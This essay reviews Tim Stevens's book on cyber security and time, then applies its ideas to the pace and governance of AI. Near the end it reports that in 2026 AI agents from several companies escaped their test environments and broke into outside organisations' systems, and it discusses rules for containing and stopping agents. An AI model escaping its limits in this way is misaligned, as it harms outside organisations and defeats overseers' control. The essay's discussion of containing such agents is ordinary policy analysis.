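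Eligible Receiver, in June 1997, was one of the first large exercises. The US government imagined a crisis in Korea that required it to send troops quickly. Several dozen National Security Agency staff played North Korean hackers, with no inside information and only code that anyone could find on the internet. After two weeks, officials called the result "frightening". They said the team could have disrupted American military command in the Pacific and done "crippling damage" to US city power grids (p. 154).

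The details stayed secret, so outsiders could not check these claims. The next year, someone broke into Defense Department systems during American military operations in Iraq, and officials took this as confirmation. The intruders turned out to be two Californian high school students and an Israeli teenager, and the Justice Department said they had not compromised classified data. A government training video still presented the case as proof that the nation was vulnerable to terrorists (p. 155).

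The systems were clearly vulnerable, but a successful break-in is weak evidence of coming disaster. Stevens notes that the Pentagon's own test teams "invariably" get into its systems (p. 150). If testers always succeed, another success does little to show whether an enemy will try or how much damage would follow.

But exercises sometimes contradict the worst forecasts. In 2002 the US Naval War College and the consulting firm Gartner held a three-day war game called "Digital Pearl Harbor". The organisers concluded that an event on that scale was unlikely and that a dedicated group of hackers could do "significant localized damage" but not halt the country's critical systems (p. 149). Stevens reports this result but draws little from it. The result suggests that an exercise can correct a frightening story when its designers allow for that outcome.

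The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, staged the Cyber ShockWave exercise before a live audience on 16 February 2010, and CNN later broadcast a two-hour special. In the scenario, malicious software spread through mobile phones, internet traffic slowed, markets faltered and power networks failed. The attack seemed to come from a Russian server, though nobody could say who was behind it. Former senior officials played the National Security Council and had to advise the president. They concluded that the country was unprepared and that the government needed more power over communications networks in an emergency (p. 165).

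Joe Lockhart, a former White House press secretary who took part, said it would be "a good thing" if the programme made people uncomfortable, because only discomfort would move Congress. Stevens acknowledges that nobody had measured the programme's effect on viewers or on policy (p. 166). The design may have influenced the conclusion, because former officials handling an emergency round a table are likely to ask what powers they lack, and less likely to ask why the phones were so easy to infect.

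Governments and businesses also prepare for the future by recruiting and training people in cyber security. Cyber Security Challenge UK, a partnership between the two, ran competitions for adults and in 2013 announced a pilot for 2,000 secondary schools. In one scenario, two teams of pupils try to break into each other's nuclear plant. When a team loses, sirens sound and television footage shows its plant in flames (p. 173). Stevens asks whether children can meaningfully consent to becoming agents of national security (pp. 175–176). This is a good question, given that a defence contractor sponsored the contest. But pupils who learn how networks fail can use that knowledge in a hospital or a shop, and the scheme was far from conscription. By March 2013 the wider competition had led to job offers for only 40 of its roughly 7,000 participants (p. 169).

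### Event, eschaton and assemblage

Stevens draws this material together in three of his four chronopolitical logics; the fourth is real time.

The logic of event is the use of single dramatic events, remembered or imagined, to guide present action. Stevens explains it through premediation, the media scholar Richard Grusin's term for the constant production of media about events before they occur. Premediation keeps the public slightly afraid, which helps governments to act, and softens the shock if the event comes (p. 194). Cyber ShockWave is his main example. The political scientist Marieke de Goede adds that rehearsing one future makes others harder to imagine (p. 195).

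Michael Dillon, a theorist of security, argues that modern states justify themselves as a kind of katechon, which in Christian theology is whatever holds back the eschaton, the end of history. Stevens applies this to cyber security. The doom stories describe the collapse of society, but they have a conservative effect because they present the state and the security industry as the only things preventing it. The work of prevention is never finished, so disaster remains near and more security is always necessary (pp. 197–199).

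This theory explains why the warnings continue through so many years without a disaster, but it has the same weakness as Kaspersky's forecast. Neither a disaster nor its absence would count against it. A disaster would show that the warners were right to be afraid, and if none happens, Stevens can say that they have postponed it again. A simpler explanation, that officials try to prevent disasters because disasters hurt people, fits much of the same evidence. The theory is most useful where fear and funding continue after the danger has clearly shrunk, but Stevens does not identify such a case.

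The logic of assemblage is the tendency of cyber security to keep recruiting people, machines and institutions because it would otherwise fall apart. Recruitment takes people's time as well as their skills, including the time of schoolchildren who have no job in return for it (pp. 183–186). Stevens describes this as "a temporal imperative to survive". But cyber security would also expand if its members were only responding to a growing internet with more to protect. He sets that explanation aside on philosophical grounds (p. 201), though evidence might have helped to decide between the two explanations.

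His recommendation does not depend on settling this. He wants people to keep political futures open, and warns against assuming that any security measure is better than none (p. 204). An exercise could keep futures open by including alternative endings, with the harm caused by the attack in one and by the government's response in another. He also defends hope, by which he means refusing to rule out a better future (p. 200). In 2018 he returned to survival and pessimism in an article on John Herz, the political scientist who named the "security dilemma", in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe.

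### Whether the warners were right

Stevens grants that there is "little doubt that governments are right to be concerned" about cyber insecurity (p. 8), but his method cannot show how concerned they should be. Studying how people imagine a threat can reveal that they exaggerate it or describe it in borrowed language, even if the threat is real.

The absence of a disaster is some evidence of how likely one was. If the chance of a cyber Pearl Harbor had been 20 per cent every year after Schwartau's article, the chance of getting through the next 25 years without one would have been less than half of one per cent. With a yearly chance of 2 per cent, it would have been about 60 per cent. The quiet years are therefore strong evidence against repeated claims that the disaster was imminent, but very little evidence against the view that it was a small, continuing risk. Preparation makes the record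 harder to interpret, because a disaster that people prevented looks the same as one that was never coming.

Some incidents since 2016 support parts of both accounts. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from an update to Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world, causing damage estimated at about $10 billion. In 2021 criminals locked computers at Colonial Pipeline. The company shut down its pipeline as a precaution, and petrol ran short in the south-eastern United States. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, rather than an attack, crashed about 8.5 million computers and grounded flights.

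Those who warned of disaster were right that software failures can spread across borders and industries. But none of the three cases resembled the combined assault Panetta described, and normal life resumed without the collapse that Clarke and Knake imagined. The CrowdStrike failure is closest to Perrow's theory, because a product meant to make computers safer brought them down. Three famous cases cannot show how often such failures happen or rule out a worse one. They do suggest that a government preparing only for an enemy's surprise attack would have prepared for the wrong kind of event.

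Brandon Valeriano, who studies cyber conflict, similarly told BRINK News, an outlet of the insurance broker Marsh & McLennan, that people who prepare for the worst case can neglect more basic and mundane problems. Stevens agrees that talk of catastrophic cyber war draws attention away from crime and espionage (p. 145), and this is probably his strongest practical objection to such talk.

The Pearl Harbor comparison has also not committed the United States to treating every cyberattack as war. Despite two decades of war talk, the country tolerates cyberattacks, and *Restraint under conditions of uncertainty* (Kaminska, 2021) sets out to explain why.

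Brantly (2021), in *Risk and uncertainty can be analyzed in cyberspace*, accepts that worries about a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" might be hyperbole, but still considers the situation dangerous. States perceive risk in cyberspace in different, often incompatible ways, which encourages instability and risk-taking. For example, one government may regard an intrusion into a power company as routine spying while the other sees preparation for war. If Brantly is right, what officials imagine affects how likely a disaster is. Research like Stevens's could therefore help estimate the risk, but only alongside evidence about what attackers can do and how well systems recover.

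## What the argument about speed implies for fast-moving AI

Stevens finished *Cyber Security and the Politics of Time* years before chatbots made AI a daily concern of governments, and no author appears to have applied the book to AI since. Any account of what it implies for AI is therefore an inference. But Stevens has written and spoken about AI, including some comments that bear on speed.

### Stevens on AI

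In *Knowledge in the grey zone*, a 2020 article in *Digital War*, Stevens explains why network defenders were turning to machine learning. Older security software compares incoming data with a database of known malicious programs. Some malware now changes its form every few seconds, so the database is always out of date. Security companies responded with software that learns what is normal for an organisation and flags anything unusual, such as a spike in transfers of commercial data. The software can raise more flags than analysts can check, and many are false alarms, so companies add more AI to sort them.

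The article does not cite the 2016 book, but it describes a change in how defenders think about time, from checking for known malware recorded in past attacks to using anomaly detection to look for threats nobody has identified yet. Stevens worries that this search puts usefulness before truth. A whistle-blower and a thief can both look anomalous, and analysts often cannot see how the software reached its result, which leaves fewer chances for oversight. He ends with a warning from Lewis Mumford, the historian of technology, against starting any automatic process that one cannot stop.

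In an interview the next year for the European Science-Media Hub's *A scientist's opinion* (2021), he was more concerned with responsibility. "People reason, machines calculate", he said. He expected defenders to let software respond to threats on its own within set limits, because the timescales leave little alternative. He worried about how to establish what counts as a decision and who answers for it, since a government cannot excuse an accidental escalation by blaming a machine. He was fairly confident that AI informed strategic decisions without determining them.

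AI has otherwise been marginal to his work. King's College London does not list it among his research interests, and the publisher's summary of his latest book, Stevens (2026), *Cyber Risk*, does not mention it. His most recent statement on the subject is a keynote to CIOR, a confederation of NATO countries' reserve officers. In the slides, Stevens (2025), *Is AI the Future of Cyber?*, he lists "policy lag" among his closing thoughts, in quotation marks and without explanation. He may have used the quotation marks to express doubt, or only because the phrase is a term of art.

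The language of acceleration that Stevens studied is still in use. He co-edited *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues, 2026), a RUSI collection on offensive cyber operations. In its foreword, an air vice-marshal recalls the British aim of being resilient in "an ever-accelerating digital world".

Other researchers have found similar ideas about time in AI policy without using his book. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identifies two recurring assumptions in international documents, that AI opens a new era and that it is inevitable. These resemble the belief in an information revolution that Stevens found in cyber security strategies. *Regulating Reality* (2025) reports interviews with people involved in governing synthetic media (images, audio and video that AI generates or alters). Most called it the latest form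 of an old problem, misrepresentation, yet all felt they were running out of time. Stevens had noticed a similar mismatch in cyber security (p. 90).

### Four views of AI's pace

Stevens found a consensus on haste in cyber security, but people argue openly about the pace of AI. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed.

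António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wants governance to speed up. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, he asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, as reported in Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He said the ability to govern AI must evolve "just as quickly as the technology itself", according to The Brussels Times.

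Stevens could accept much of what Guterres wants the framework to contain. Independent evaluations and shared reports of serious incidents and near misses would help governments notice problems sooner, which is compatible with his defence of slow policy. But he would question the standard that institutions must match AI's speed, because they will always fail to meet it if AI keeps accelerating. Guterres's own examples also count against that standard. In Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he tells the Security Council that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy earned trust because society held their makers to account. Regulators built those systems of accountability over decades, often by investigating accidents one at a time.

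Others want development to slow down. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported developing it.

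This goes further than Stevens, who defends slowness only in policymaking. But it fits his objection to technological determinism, because the signatories treat the pace as something people choose. It also follows Mumford's advice fairly closely. Stevens would probably be warier of the statement's picture of the future. It mentions possible human extinction, and people who claim to be holding back the end of the world can ask for a great deal of power. He would want to know who decides that scientists agree, and whether the ban could ever end. These are fair questions about whoever would enforce a ban, but they don't show that the danger is imaginary.

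Governments that see AI as a race want to go faster. The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race* and compared the contest to the space race, much as President Obama had spoken of a "Sputnik moment" about supercomputers. In Britain, Anne Keast-Butler, director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, made a related argument in May 2026, warning that the West risks losing the conflict in cyberspace, according to Arab News' *UK cyberspying chief calls AI ‘an unstoppable force’ and warns about Russia* (2026).

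Stevens accepts that states compete and that adversaries use new tools. He would object to the word "unstoppable" because it leaves out the people who decide what to build, including those who write plans for winning races. He would also ask what the race is for. In his account of supercomputing, speed made the headlines, but industrial users often cared more about reliability and ease of use (p. 82). A country could likewise aim for the most dependable AI instead of the first, though that would not help much if a rival's faster system could break into its networks.

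Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think many people overstate how fast AI is moving. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products and from adoption, which depends on how fast people and organisations change. Factories took decades to gain the full benefit of electricity because owners had to redesign them around it. Narayanan and Kapoor later explained that by "normal" they did not mean mundane or predictable.

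This view is the closest to Stevens's own, and it gives an economic explanation for his idea that slow humans keep machine time from taking over. But how quickly the average organisation adopts AI is a poor guide to security. A criminal can use a new system the day it appears, while a hospital may need years to adopt it, and one capable attacker may be enough to harm many slow adopters. Stevens insists that many different kinds of time coexist, which should make him cautious about any single figure for how fast AI is spreading.

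### What the measurements show

Stevens defines acceleration as an increase in the frequency of events, and distinguishes it from speed (p. 75). He then relies on people's impressions instead of measurement, as he does with lag (p. 85). Setting measurement aside leaves out some of the best evidence about AI.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests of AI systems into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend. Epoch also runs FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark whose hardest problems make up Tier 4. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent of it. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on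 a revised version.

These results establish that AI is improving very fast, which is more than the officials Stevens quotes could show by calling technological change "relentless". They are weaker evidence that the improvement is accelerating, because a steady 14 points a year is a constant speed on Epoch's scale. The jump in November equaled about four months of progress at that rate, but one jump may not begin a new trend. The FrontierMath scores cannot settle whether improvement is accelerating either, because once a system solves nearly all of a test's problems, the test can no longer measure how fast its successors improve.

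AI benchmark scores do not measure how fast society is changing. Anyone who uses them that way makes a leap similar to one the UK government made in 2011, when it compared growth in the information revolution with growth in the Industrial Revolution and suggested that the newer rate was three times as fast. Stevens calls this measure crude (p. 75).

But measurement also provides a check on people's own sense of speed, which Stevens warns them to be careful about trusting. In his discussion of *Speed and acceleration*, he notes that the Victorians thought street lighting and public sanitation had carried them into a new era (p. 76). An observer in 2026 cannot tell from impressions alone whether they are making the same mistake, but an index can at least contradict those impressions.

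In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published an update whose authors all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Earlier, even the author who expected AI to replace the best researchers soonest gave only even odds that it would do so before 2029.

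This forecast has dates and probabilities that readers will soon be able to compare with events, unlike the undated warnings of cyber disaster that Stevens criticised. The exception for a slowdown makes the forecast a little harder to refute, but it also allows for the possibility that people could change the outcome. Treating the forecast as one more apocalyptic story would miss these differences.

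The group's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one AI company. If that is right and the effect grows, acceleration has a cause that Stevens did not consider in detail, because better AI would speed up the research that produces the next AI. Stevens does borrow a term that fits this feedback, "thickened history", which the political scientist Mark Beissinger uses for periods when events come too fast to comprehend and increasingly cause one another (p. 77). Beissinger was writing about political challenges during the collapse of the Soviet Union. An estimate from one company is still weak evidence that the feedback will continue.

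### Time to deliberate

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Specialists can test a model for dangerous abilities in 30 days, though a legislature can do very little in that time. The arrangement could therefore suit Stevens's division of labour, provided someone has already decided what the testers should look for and which results should delay a release. Otherwise the testers would have to make those policy decisions themselves while testing.

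Events that June showed that a government can move quickly when it wants to. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. In October, Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, published an analysis describing the overall result as a licensing system in practice, although the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement.

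The withdrawal is good evidence against the idea that AI is unstoppable, at least for models that run on a company's own computers. It also gives some support to William Scheuerman's argument that speed favours executives over legislatures. But haste cannot explain everything about the framework. In early November, months after the order, the administration was still refusing to release information about it, even though it had had plenty of time to publish the rules.

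Whether legislators have time depends partly on what they regulate. A law that named particular models would soon be obsolete. Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched Claude Fable 5.2 eight days after Fable's release. A law that required developers to test their models, report serious incidents and pay for the harm they cause would stay relevant much longer, because it would not depend on which model was best.

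It also depends on whether a mistake can be undone. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall copies that other people have downloaded. If legislators take an extra year, an irreversible release may happen before they decide, and Stevens's defence of slow policy is little help with this. The better response is to delay the release while people deliberate, as an access period does on a small scale.

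Network defenders do have less time. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that organisations used to talk about installing critical security updates in days and that this was "coming down to minutes", according to Sky News' *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats* (2026). His other warnings were about badly written code and obsolete equipment that cannot be updated. Those problems are decades old, and governments could have acted on them without hurrying.

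### Setting rules for machines

Stevens's advice to leave fast decisions to machines depends on people setting the rules. In the CREST article he wrote that automated systems learn and adapt but are "essentially 'dumb'", which was a reasonable description of much security software at the time. Even in 2021, the European Science-Media Hub's *The AI-cyber nexus* described software that could repair or spread itself as experimental.

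The word no longer fits the best systems. Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026), a RUSI commentary, says a preview version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos reportedly helped identify 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, where earlier testing with another Claude model had found 22. The comparison is rough, because nobody disclosed how serious the 271 were. According to Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking*, Alexander Babuta of the Alan Turing Institute said the model can also exploit previously unknown flaws in real systems by itself, but he was optimistic about the outlook. In NYU Tandon's *The New AI Model That Could Steal Your Life Savings*, Rachel Greenstadt, a professor at New York University, similarly called the risk real but not unprecedented.

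In Stevens's defence, such a system may still only calculate and not understand what it is doing, but his practical advice does not depend on that. An engineer can roughly predict what a traffic filter will do, but not which steps an AI agent will choose to reach a goal, and so cannot write a rule for each step. In 2026 agents from several AI companies left their test environments and broke into outside organisations' systems, despite the limits set for them.

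People can still set rules for such systems, but they need different rules. These have to cover what an agent can reach, who is watching it and how someone can stop it, and they have to hold even when the agent does something its designers did not foresee. Specialists have a harder job than CREST's readers would expect, because they can't just write the rules and leave the split-second decisions to the machine. They also need evidence that the limits work before the agent starts. Collecting that evidence takes time, which is a reason to slow some deployments as well as some policies.

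Stevens's later work is more useful on this than the CREST article. In 2020 he asked whether people are really "in the loop" if they only choose between options that machines give them. Oxford Political Review's *Governing Acceleration* (2026) makes a similar point about war, where commanders keep formal authority over force while AI quickly filters the data and ranks the recommendations. A commander who has a minute to approve a list of targets may have no chance to question it, even though the approval legally counts as the commander's decision.

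Stevens's 2021 question about who is responsible for a machine's decision is also easier to answer than it may seem. An agent's developers take weeks or months to decide when to test it, what to connect it to and whether to release it. A court or regulator can examine those decisions at its own pace, however quickly the agent acted. Guterres told the Security Council that AI must not become "a convenient alibi", and Stevens had said almost the same thing about governments that blame a machine for escalation.
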